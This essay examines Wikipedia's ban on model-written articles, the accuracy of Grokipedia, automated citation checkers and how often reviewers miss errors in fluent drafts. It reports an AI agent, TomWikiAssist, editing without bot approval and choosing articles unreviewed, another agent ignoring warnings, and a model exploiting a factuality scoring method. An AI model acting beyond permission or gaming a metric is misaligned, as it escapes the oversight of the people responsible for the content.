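Even with the ban, Wikipedia still relies on reviews that nobody can see. An editor who asks a model to correct punctuation still has to notice if the model has changed the meaning. The March guideline warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and leave text that the cited source no longer supports. Marta might accept a copyedit as quickly as she accepted a draft. The same risk is larger in translation, and editors have already placed restrictions on translators from the Open Knowledge Association, one of the projects that relied on human review.

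Even when Joel restores the article after a presumptive removal, other editors have to take his word that he has read the six sources.

Supporters can answer that the remaining uses require much less trust. A bad copyedit damages a sentence that a human wrote from a source, and the earlier version remains available for comparison. Someone who restores a deleted article has volunteered for a specific task, under their own account, after a public warning that the text may be unsound. This doesn't prove that they did the work, but it makes them more likely to have done it than someone who just pasted in a draft. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, disagrees about the remaining uses. He told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but did not think it strict enough.

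### Careful editors and honest ones

Under the ban, another editor can have Joel's article deleted without finding a fault in it, even though he checked every claim. Supporters could reply that he loses very little, because the model saved him 25 minutes on the earlier figures and, having read the sources, he can write the article himself. That reply is fairly strong for a fluent writer who has the sources at hand. It is weaker for the researcher in Jakarta, who needs help composing English sentences. The copyediting exception would cover her spelling and punctuation, but most of her difficulty would remain.

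A system that relies on admissions also penalizes honesty. If a volunteer asks Joel whether he used a model and he says yes, the volunteer can be certain enough to remove his work, whereas Marta can say nothing and leave the volunteer with only a suspicion. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, warned at the September panel that without proper disclosure "we could enter this culture of much greater distrust". A rule that penalizes disclosure may contribute to that distrust.

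The burden on careful editors would be easier to justify if they were a small share of the people using models. Nobody can count them, because others can't see who reviewed the text carefully. The information page offers one way to save their articles. A reviewer may move a model-written article to draft space instead of seeking its deletion if there is a reasonable prospect of repair, for instance because the topic merits an article and an editor in good standing "carefully reviews or completely rewrites" the text. The page lists an article, "Artwork title", that began as raw model output and survives, but editors can't count on careful review to save an article.

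### Suspicion of people who write like models

Some people wrote like chatbots before chatbots existed. Alex Lum, an Australian who has edited Wikipedia for more than 20 years, told Information Age that many volunteers point to em dashes as evidence of AI. "But the Wikipedia style is to use em dashes," he said.

The March guideline addresses this by requiring more than stylistic or linguistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies and looking at the editor's other recent edits. This protects editors better than their text, because a volunteer can remove a paragraph without sanctioning anyone. The information page's requirement of near certainty should protect the paragraph, but a confident volunteer may feel certain on weak evidence.

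Model-written text can also bring suspicion on editors who didn't add it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the September panel that some flags on her students' work traced back to model-written text already in the articles they were editing. A volunteer who looked at the flagged page without checking its edit history could have blamed the student for text that someone else had added.

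Supporters can point out that mistaken removals are reversible, since Wikipedia keeps earlier versions and administrators can restore deleted pages. That may be enough for an experienced editor, but a newcomer whose first article is removed might not know they can contest the decision, or might not want to take the time to prove they wrote the text themselves.

An encyclopedia written mostly by people can also contain many errors. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a German newspaper, examined 1,000 randomly chosen German Wikipedia articles and found problems in more than one in three, as heise online reported in August 2025. About 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained demonstrably false information. Supporters of the ban can accept these findings, because they argue that volunteers already have more errors than they can fix, and that a person who spends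 ten minutes on a draft shouldn't be able to add more faster than anyone can check the text.

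## The case for judging accuracy alone, with machines doing the checking

Marta's bridge article was correct, although she never opened a source. For a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened, it is as good as Joel's. People who would judge text by accuracy alone have this reader in mind. They want articles to be true and properly sourced, and they value human review only for the errors it removes. If a program removed more errors, a volunteer spending 90 minutes on six sources would be a bottleneck.

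Some Wikipedia editors hold part of this view and would enforce the existing content rules whether or not a model wrote the text. Elon Musk has gone much further. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, Musk wrote that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

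### WikiCrow's articles on genes

Supporters' best early evidence came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory. Its system WikiCrow searched scientific papers and wrote Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) sampled 375 statements from WikiCrow's and Wikipedia's articles on 240 genes. Experts judged each statement without knowing where it came from. They found that the cited source did not support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6% of Wikipedia's had no citation.

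Genes are an unusually good subject for a machine because the claims are narrow and the sources are mostly scientific papers. The result is weak evidence of how well a machine would write a politician's biography, where the sources are scattered and people disagree about what matters. A year later, Grokipedia covered every kind of subject.

### How accurate Grokipedia is

Grokipedia opened with 885,279 entries and now has more than six million. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the launch articles it collected were derived from Wikipedia under Wikipedia's licence, and that these articles were on average 90% similar to the originals. Any accuracy score for Grokipedia therefore partly measures the work of Wikipedia's volunteers.

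*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) audited Grokipedia's versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. A small OpenAI model extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia version and compared them with the corresponding Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8%, and didn't settle the other 19.1%. When claims were checked against a list of vetted websites instead, 73.4% were supported, 1.7% were contradicted, and 24.9% were left unsettled.

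Even if only 1.8% of claims are false, an article could contain several, because Grokipedia's articles in the audit averaged 7,376 words. The true share may be lower, because the model that judged the claims made mistakes. Among 99 claims that a human annotator reviewed, the model had labeled 33 "contradicted", but the annotator counted only 24.

Saeed and Razniewski also had GPT-5 mini write articles on the same subjects from memory. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims in those articles and contradicted 0.8%, both better than Grokipedia's figures. Accuracy is therefore different from sourcing, since an article written from memory can be accurate without giving readers any sources to check it against.

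The audit didn't test whether Grokipedia's own citations support its text. *What did Elon change?* looked at which sources Grokipedia cites. Grokipedia articles without Wikipedia's licence were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's versions to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable". Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, a trivial share of its citations, but Wikipedia didn't cite it at all. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that the earlier studies used Grokipedia's first version, which was much wordier than its second, so some of their figures may be out of date. The supplement to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) has newer data, from September 2026, on 200 articles about core topics. Grokipedia still cited fewer sources per 1,000 words than Wikipedia, and academic works made up a smaller share of its citations in 88% of the matched pairs.

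Al Jazeera's *What's Grokipedia, Musk's AI-powered rival to Wikipedia?* (2025) gives an example of a citation that could not support its claim. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist stated that her father had died in May 2021, and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs.

A year after Grokipedia's launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors. He also found that AI is good at retrieving details from obscure parts of the internet, which could help a human editor who then checks them.

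### What happens to corrections

Errors matter less if someone fixes them quickly. On Grokipedia, a reader can suggest a correction but can't make it. According to *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?* (Gil, 2026), Grok is supposed to review each suggestion, which moves through a public queue from "in review" to either "rejected" or "approved" and then "implemented". This could take only minutes, much less time than a talk-page argument on Wikipedia.

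Then the queue apparently stopped on 24 April 2026. Researchers for the publication Lawfare noticed in the summer, when they suggested adding that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other users had already suggested the same change, but the article still described this as a future event. Antipov (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* that 13,000 edits were waiting by August. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again rechecking some entries and processing suggestions.

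For about five months, a reader who knew an article was wrong could do nothing about it. On Wikipedia, which also has backlogs, a reader who spots a wrong date can usually correct it without waiting for the site's owner to restart a program.

### How an automated citation check works

Someone who rejects Grokipedia could still let machines check articles that people submit to Wikipedia. The usual procedure has four steps:

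1. **Split the text into claims.** The program finds a citation and the words it is supposed to support. One sentence can contain several claims, for example that a bridge opened in 1911 and was the first of its kind in the county.
2. **Retrieve the source.** The program follows the link, downloads the page, strips out menus and advertisements, and looks for the relevant passage.
3. **Judge support.** A language model compares the claim with the passage and returns a verdict, such as "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". If the source gives 1911 as the year the railway ordered the bridge, the model should reject the claim that it opened that year.
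4. **Report.** The program shows an editor the verdict and an explanation, and the editor decides what to do.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a Wikimedia Foundation researcher's test of these steps on 300 edits from December 2025 that appeared to add a reference to English Wikipedia. The program couldn't reach a verdict on almost half the citations. About 10% were excluded at the start, mostly because they had no web link, as with a printed book. About 25% of the websites blocked the program, and another 10% or so returned a page without the necessary text, often because of a paywall.

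The researcher also took 51 claims from editors with fewer than ten edits and compared them with their sources by hand. Their sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and didn't support 25%. The rest had foreign-language sources or links that no longer worked properly.

Partial support is common because a typical sentence in the sample contained four or five facts. One sentence said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when it joined A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the signing but not the year, or the year but not that Soundgarden was among the first. Many editors would accept such a source and rely on other footnotes for the rest. A program that flagged every sentence not fully supported by one source would overwhelm them with warnings.

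Even so, machines are better suited to the scale of the problem. Editors using Wikipedia's visual editor added citations in 78,460 edits that December. A program that could assess only half of those edits would still check nearly one a minute, which no group of volunteers is likely to do.

### Checkers that volunteers can use

An early system called SIDE, described in 2023, flagged doubtful citations on Wikipedia and searched the web for better ones. People preferred SIDE's replacements 70% of the time for the tenth of citations it ranked as most doubtful, according to the University of Edinburgh. Wikipedia users were less enthusiastic. Scientific American reported that 21% preferred SIDE's citations, 10% preferred the existing ones and 39% had no preference.

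Volunteers have since built checkers with general-purpose language models. In *AI Source Verification*, Alaexis describes one that lets an editor click a footnote and get a verdict. It detects about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis warns that most of its flags will be wrong, because most citations on Wikipedia are good.

Suppose 3% of 1,000 citations are bad. The tool would catch 21 of the 30 bad ones and could wrongly flag up to 145 of the 970 good ones, so as few as about one flag in eight would be correct. If 25% were bad, as in the newcomers' sample, it would catch 175 of the 250 bad ones and could wrongly flag up to 112 of the 750 good ones, so at least about three flags in five would be correct.

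The tool should therefore be most useful on text that is likely to be bad, including many unreviewed model drafts. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that, of the articles a detector flagged in Wiki Education's programs, only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that failed verification. If the tool finds no problems in an article, that still proves little, since it misses about three bad citations in ten. Whether the tool does better than a person depends on how many errors human reviewers miss, which experiments with planted errors have measured.

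Other programs look for text with no citation at all. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained for this task beat larger general-purpose ones across 18 languages. Such models could help editions with few volunteers and little money, although someone would still have to find the missing sources.

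### Finding contradictions

A false claim can also conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that searches the rest of Wikipedia for statements that contradict a given fact. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools, including chatbots. On average, they found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE.

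The researchers then ran CLAIRE on 700 facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, which suggests that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact on the site. Supporters of machine checking can point out that human editors had left all 23 in place.

But nearly half of CLAIRE's flags were wrong. It confused people with the same name and treated harmless rounding as a contradiction. On a harder set of facts, it ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer one might do better. Even a correct flag shows only that two statements conflict, so an editor has to open the sources to find out which is wrong.

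### What newer checkers do well, and what they still get wrong

Recent systems are better at recognizing a fake reference than at deciding whether a real one supports a claim. *CiteCheck* (2026) compares references with records of published work, and classified 88.9% correctly in a test on physics citations that included invented and altered ones. *RefVerifier* (September 2026) checks whether the cited papers support the claims in a scientific manuscript. It takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, but its verdicts matched the reference verdicts only 71% of the time on real manuscripts. *RefVerifier* also says that wider use depends on legal access to the full text of sources, which a better model wouldn't provide.

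This is the wrong way round for Wikipedia, because in Wiki Education's sample fake references were the rarer fault.

A checker's verdicts also depend on where it looks for evidence. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported that Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported. The scoring method also counted repeated claims, irrelevant claims and sentences that weren't claims as supported, and one model trained to score well had exploited this. If Wikipedia accepted any text that passed an automatic check, people could adjust their drafts in the same way to get them accepted.

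A checker may share the drafting model's mistakes, too. Suppose a draft has 100 claims and ten are wrong. A checker that catches 70% of errors would leave three. But if five of the errors came from a misreading that the checker repeats, it would miss all five and, catching 70% of the rest, leave six or seven. The Open Knowledge Association had translators use a second model to check the first one's work, which should help if the two models make different mistakes.

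### Emphasis

Even a perfect citation check covers only the claims an article makes. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same subjects from left-leaning, conservative and neutral viewpoints. In articles on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, words from a list that included "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" appeared 5.6 more times per 1,000 words in the left-leaning versions than in the conservative ones. The share of verifiable claims that were true differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between viewpoints. A fact-checker could pass both versions even though they would give readers different ideas of colonial rule.

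*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) found differences of this kind in biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's article seemed to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Compared with Wikipedia's, Grokipedia's biographies were further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative.

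These comparisons don't show which encyclopedia is fairer, and human review doesn't guarantee neutrality. A supporter of machine checking could also use a program to measure slant, but a measurement can't settle how much space a politician's voting record deserves beside a scandal. Wikipedia editors argue about that in public and have to give reasons.

### TomWikiAssist and the question of who answers for the text

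TomWikiAssist, an account that wrote several articles in March 2026, was apparently a software agent built with Anthropic's model Claude, though some editors suspected a human prank. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account's article on Long Bets was a "competent summary", but patrollers recognized it as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that an AI agent ran it and posted a promise to take responsibility for the accuracy of its edits.

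The administrator Chaotic Enby blocked the agent for running a bot without approval, and later asked whether the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. According to the agent's answer in its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and the operator hadn't reviewed the edits. The post calls the block fair but criticizes editors for barely discussing the edits themselves.

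Someone who cares only about accuracy should have some sympathy with that complaint, because deleting the articles would help no reader if they were sound. But nothing backed the promise of responsibility. A block takes away a volunteer's reputation and hobby, but it has no such effect on a program, whose operator can start another account. Wikipedia's rule against revealing users' identities also hindered editors who wanted to hold a person responsible. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings.

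In June, Jimmy Wales told AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough", Kitson reported. He would accept agents that alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss. A false alarm from such an agent would waste some of a volunteer's time but put nothing false in an article. Wales's objection is about reliability, so it could be resolved with better models. But if no person had read an article, editors would still have no one to question about it.

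## What an editor must do to review a draft properly

An editor can answer questions about an article only if they have done the work behind it. English Wikipedia's ban has made this work less common, but editors must still do it when they restore model-written text after a presumptive removal or review drafts on projects that accept them.

Suppose Joel asks a model for an article about a public bathhouse in the fictional English town of Ormsley, and gets this:

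> The Alder Street Baths are a former public bathhouse in the market town of Ormsley. In 1902, after an outbreak of typhoid, the town council commissioned the building from the architect Henry Marlow, who gave it a red-brick front and a glazed roof. The baths opened on 4 May 1904 with two pools and 36 private washing rooms. By 1910 they drew more than 80,000 visitors a year, which made them the busiest in the county. Attendance fell after 1945 as more homes got bathrooms, and the council closed the washing rooms in 1958. The pools stayed open until 1987, when inspectors found corrosion in the roof. A local campaign saved the building from demolition, and in 1994 it reopened as a community arts centre, with a theatre in the larger pool hall. Many visitors consider it one of the finest Edwardian bathhouses in the region.

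Each sentence has a footnote. The sources are a published history of the town, newspaper articles from 1904 and 1994, and an entry in a heritage register. In this example, all four exist and are about the right building.

### Before opening the footnotes

Joel first decides whether the baths merit an article. Wikipedia's test, called notability, is roughly whether reliable sources independent of the subject have covered it in some depth. The draft doesn't help him decide, because a model can produce an article on almost anything. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives the example of a prompt for an article about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

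The editor then looks for sources himself. Starting from the footnotes would show whether the draft matches its sources, but not whether better ones exist. Wunsch (2026), in *Sources and Verifiability in the Age of AI*, describes asking ChatGPT about Michelangelo's sculpture *Dying Slave*. It produced a competent overview and a bibliography of mostly real works. When Wunsch asked it to connect the information to specific sources, it linked to various websites instead of the major books it had just listed. The reason it gave was that most of those books can't be read in full online.

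Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models also warns that a model may not recommend the best sources, which can bias an article.

In Joel's case, a search of a newspaper archive finds a 2019 report that the arts centre had closed and the building was empty. None of the draft's four sources mentions this, so he could have confirmed every footnote and still left readers believing the centre was open.

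### Claim by claim

Next, Joel splits the draft into checkable claims. A sentence often contains several. In the newcomers' edits described on Wikimedia Phabricator, some sentences listing awards or roles contained more than ten.

Joel counts 17 claims in the passage, though another editor might divide it differently. For each one he opens the cited source and looks for the words that support it.

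| Claims in the draft | Cited source | What Joel finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A former public bathhouse in Ormsley | Heritage register | Supported |
| 2. Council commissioned it in 1902; 3. after a typhoid outbreak | Town history, p. 109 | Both supported |
| 4. Marlow was the architect; 5. red-brick front and glazed roof | Heritage register | Both supported |
| 6. Opened on 4 May 1904; 7. two pools and 36 washing rooms | 1904 newspaper | Both supported |
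| 8. More than 80,000 visitors a year by 1910 | Town history, p. 112 | Partly supported: the figure is for 1910 alone |
| 9. Busiest in the county | Town history, p. 112 | Not supported |
| 10. Attendance fell after 1945; 11. because more homes had bathrooms | Town history, p. 131 | The fall is there, but no cause |
| 12. Washing rooms closed in 1958 | Town history, p. 131 | Supported |
| 13. Pools closed in 1987 after inspectors found corrosion | 1994 newspaper | Supported |
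| 14. Campaign prevented demolition; 15. reopened in 1994 as an arts centre; 16. theatre in the larger pool hall | 1994 newspaper | All supported, but the wording is nearly identical |
| 17. Many visitors consider it among the region's finest | Heritage register | Not supported: the entry calls it "a good example of its type" |

Claim 9 reads well, but the source does not support it. On page 112 the historian writes that more than 80,000 people used the baths in 1910, "their busiest year". The draft turned a comparison between years into a comparison between bathhouses. A reviewer who skimmed the page would see the right building, the right number and the word "busiest", and might well accept the claim.

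Real citation errors can be just as slight. According to one sentence in the Wikimedia sample, future space missions may coat spacecraft walls with radiation-resistant paints made from fungi. The cited article discussed such paints in connection with space travel, but the researcher found no support for the part about future missions and marked the claim unsupported. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entry on "culminating point", a concept from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the wrong chapter of his book.

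Wiki Education's *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?* tells instructors to watch for plausible information that seems consistent with a source but doesn't seem to have come from it, which it describes as a hallmark of AI-written Wikipedia content. If a citation is too vague to check easily, the student has to add page numbers.

Copying the supporting words beside each claim helps because a reviewer who has read a source can still misremember how much it supports. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, a September 2026 paper about using models as graders, includes a small test in which each quantitative claim in a set of grading criteria had to match a verbatim quotation from its source. Five of the first fifteen claims failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence, although the author had read the papers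 and was under no deadline. Fifteen claims are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the result suggests that having read the sources isn't enough to prevent such errors.

When the cited source doesn't support a claim, Joel can correct the claim, find a source that does support it, or cut it. He changes claims 8 and 9 to "In 1910, their busiest year, the baths drew more than 80,000 visitors." He deletes the last sentence and the explanation about home bathrooms, which is probably true but would need its own source.

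If a source turns out to be invented, Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide recommends that the editor remove both the footnote and the text it was meant to support. Deleting only the footnote would leave an unsourced claim, and a later editor might cite a real source that doesn't support it either.

Finding a new source is often the right fix. The Wikimedia researcher thought most of the partly supported claims were probably true and just had the wrong citation. But an editor who searches for a page that agrees with a sentence may settle for the first one they find, even if it is a travel site that copied the sentence from somewhere else.

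### Omissions, emphasis and borrowed wording

After the table is done, Joel still has to add the 2019 closure. He also checks whether the article gives each part of the building's history reasonable space, and whether its opening makes claims that the rest doesn't support. Editors who write without a model often make this last mistake. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues found that about 22% of the claims in the opening sections of Wikipedia biographies had no support in the body of the same article.

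Joel then compares the draft's wording with the sources. The information page warns that a model's summary of copyrighted text can paraphrase it too closely or include whole snippets of it. A claim check can easily miss this, because text that closely follows its source is also the easiest to verify. Claims 14 to 16 passed that check immediately, but Joel has to rewrite them because their wording is too close to the sources.

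After saving the article, Joel stays available for questions. If an editor asks on the talk page where the figure of 80,000 comes from, even months later, he can use his notes from the claim check to give the source page and explain why he dropped the comparison with the rest of the county. Wunsch tells his students that a Wikipedia article should be easy to "reverse engineer", so that anyone can work out how its editors built it from the sources.

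Proofreading covers very little of this. Marta would read the passage for grammar, flow and tone, and she might well soften or delete the sentence about visitors' opinions because it sounds like a brochure. But she wouldn't decide whether the baths merit an article, look for other sources, open the cited ones, find out about the closure, or notice the copied wording. She also wouldn't catch the claim about the county, however carefully she read, because nothing is wrong with it as prose.

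### What the work costs

Checking an article with 60 claims would take four hours if each claim took four minutes. At the density of the Ormsley passage, 60 claims would fill a little over 500 words, so this would be a short article.

The four minutes per claim are an assumption, and the total time depends heavily on it. The University of Victoria Libraries in Canada publishes a "claim audit" in which students check five to eight claims from a chatbot's answer in 10 to 15 minutes, opening each source and recording the exact quotation. At that rate, roughly two minutes a claim, 60 claims would take about two hours. In the railway bridge example, Joel spent 90 minutes on twelve claims because he read all six sources. At his rate, 60 claims would take seven and a half hours.

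The time needed to check a claim also varies widely around the average. An editor may check three claims against the same web page in a minute, but one claim from a book in another city's library can mean a week's wait. These estimates exclude the time spent searching independently for sources and making corrections.

English Wikipedia may receive 110 to 200 suspect articles a day. If each took four hours to check, volunteers would need 440 to 800 hours a day. The person who requested a draft may be the least able to check it, even though they are the obvious candidate.

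### How 16 editors described their own reviews

*LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who had used language models in their editing, 11 in conversations of about an hour each and five by email. The participants had made between about ten and more than 159,000 edits, and nearly all who named a model had used ChatGPT.

The editors described three strategies, which Zhou and colleagues call evaluation, verification and modification.

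Editors evaluated a suggestion by judging whether it made sense and improved the writing. One editor generated the same answer several times and compared answers from several chatbots to check that they were consistent. This can expose an answer that a model has more or less made up. But several models could repeat the same popular mistake, and their agreement wouldn't show what a cited page contains.

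Editors checked facts and sources. One very experienced editor said he had to check every word a model wrote. He searched the web for the terms and phrases it used, and asked friends when he had questions. Before publication, editors also toned down overly positive language, fixed links and references that ChatGPT had mangled, and adapted the text to Wikipedia's format.

Only verification would have caught the error about the county. An editor could spend an hour on evaluation and modification, and honestly describe the result as heavily reviewed, without opening a source. The strategies also start from the model's text, so an editor using them won't necessarily find the 2019 report.

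The study relied on the editors' own accounts and didn't check their edits against the sources. One veteran said that over two years fewer people had to clean up after him, which he took as a sign that his work had improved. He may be right, but people could also have checked his edits less because the prose was smoother. Zhou and colleagues also note that they interviewed only people who had used models and can't estimate how common each practice is.

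### Why newcomers struggle

Newcomers to Wikipedia have usually learned its rules by doing small jobs, such as fixing grammar, and seeing how other editors react. With a language model, a newcomer can start with a complete article. They then have to decide whether each source is reliable, whether the tone is neutral and whether each detail belongs, before they have had any practice.

One newcomer told Zhou and colleagues that even after reading a model's text several times, they did "not know whether it is needed or not". They recognized the problem only after another editor pointed it out. This person had read the draft carefully but didn't know what to look for, so advice to review it more carefully wouldn't have helped. An editor with 20 years of experience said a new user would "just accept, accept, accept", whereas he quickly knows what Wikipedia allows.

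Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model could guide newcomers in stages, for instance by prompting them to name the sources they would consider before it offers any text. They admit that some newcomers may want to start with a whole article whether or not they have a model, in which case the model isn't what interrupted their learning.

Some parts of a review need much less experience than others. Anyone who has the town history can check whether it compares the baths with others in the county. Judging whether the baths merit an article takes more familiarity with Wikipedia. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a new exercise that starts with the easier part. Participants choose an article in which a detector flagged an earlier participant's text, read the cited source, and try to verify the information. The organization is also changing its peer review exercise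 so that students check one another's claims against the sources.

### What Wiki Education found in 178 articles

Wiki Education designed these exercises after checking its own participants' work. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the 178 articles, out of 3,078, that the detector Pangram had flagged.

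They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) had any. More than two-thirds (at least 119) failed verification. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

The last finding is the most damaging. A single unsupported sentence can make an article fail verification, so many articles written without a model would fail too. Walden and colleagues found that the accessible sources did not support about 30% of the claims in the body of Wikipedia biographies. If each claim independently had a 30% chance of failing, an article with ten claims would contain at least one failure 97% of the time. The two-thirds failure rate therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the flagged articles from ordinary ones. But an editor who had worked from the sources could hardly have produced an article in which nearly every citation fails.

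The staff didn't put a matching set of unflagged articles through the same review, so the audit can't show exactly how much worse the flagged ones were. It also probably missed drafts that editors had thoroughly rewritten, so its results apply best to text that people pasted in with few changes.

After the month of reviewing, Wiki Education staff moved recent articles back to sandboxes, which are practice pages outside the encyclopedia. They cut others down to stubs, very short articles with only the material they could keep, and proposed deleting those they thought were beyond saving. Other Wikipedia editors objected to several of the proposed deletions and removed the notices. Wiki Education concluded that the cleanup had taken far more time than the original editors had probably spent, and that its staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in less time than they spent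 verifying the generated ones.

Most of the edits they reverted had seemed acceptable "with a cursory review". Marta's two readings of the bridge article were also cursory.

### Whether newer models have fixed the problem

The audit covered articles written up to mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But at Wiki Education's panel in September 2026, Ross said matching claims to sources was still the weak point. Wunsch added that chatbots favor free websites over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. In the flagged passages he checks, he usually can't find the information in the cited source, or at least not on the cited page. When he can, the source is almost always a website.

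Ross and Wunsch were speaking from experience with particular students, but measurements on a simpler task are consistent with their account. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites results from October 2026 in which models summarized a document they were given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported information in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries, while the older GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did so in 5.6%. A reviewer therefore still has to open the sources, even if the model was given them in advance, and a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

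### The acts of active co-authorship

Joel does most of his work before he saves anything. If he leaves the model's draft in a chat window and saves only the corrected article to Wikipedia, the edit history won't show that he removed the phrase "busiest in the county."

An editor could leave a record of corrections by saving the raw draft on Wikipedia before correcting it, but the information page prohibits putting unaltered model output in draft or user space. Translators, however, may keep a raw translation in either space while they work on it, provided they immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. Other editors can then compare the raw and corrected versions.

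For an article that Joel saves only after he has finished reviewing it, the acts and their traces are as follows.

| Act | Visible trace |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the topic merits an article | None, unless he explains the decision on the talk page |
| Search for sources independently of the draft | Partial: sources he adds appear in the article, but nobody can tell that the draft lacked them |
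| Split the draft into claims | None, unless he publishes his notes |
| Open each source and find the supporting passage | None; a page number may be his or the model's |
| Correct, cut or re-source claims that fail | None, because the faulty version was never on the site |
| Add what the draft omitted and tone down what it overstated | Partial: the result is visible, but the change isn't |
| Compare the wording with the sources and rewrite close paraphrase | None |
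| Answer objections after publication | Yes: signed and dated comments on the talk page |

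## How often reviewers miss errors in fluent drafts

Joel caught the false claim about the Alder Street Baths, but another careful editor might have missed it. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known ones in drafts and counting how many the reviewers fix.

A search of research preprints found no experiment measuring how often encyclopedia editors miss errors in fluent drafts. The evidence comes from people doing similar work, mostly doctors, and only some of it applies to Wikipedia.

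### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four.

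Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth told the parent of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the error in the fourth draft.

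At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. An encyclopedia editor who has visibly reworked a draft may also have left errors in it.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from 20 doctors and four errors. It also doesn't show how many of the same problems the doctors would have missed when writing the replies themselves. Doctors answer messages between appointments, while a Wikipedia editor like Joel can take a week over an article and open a source for every claim. The doctors in the study probably relied mostly on what they already knew. But they had years of training in the subject and the patient's message alongside the draft. A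 volunteer writing about a bathhouse may have neither advantage. The result applies best to reviewers like Marta, who judge a draft by reading it.

People without special training did worse in a test of text editing. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), 35 participants customized a travel agency's emails with a chatbot that suggested edits. The researchers instructed the chatbot to insert subtle factual errors about half the time, and chose destinations Americans were unlikely to know well, such as Madagascar. In the basic version of the task, participants kept out only 23.4% of the false suggestions. However, they had about six minutes, and little depended on the result.

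### The nearest evidence from Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors have reviewed model-written text in a field trial, but the texts were only a few words long. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 375 editors saw suggestions for the short description that appears under an article's title in search results, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. Editors could accept a suggestion, change it, or write their own.

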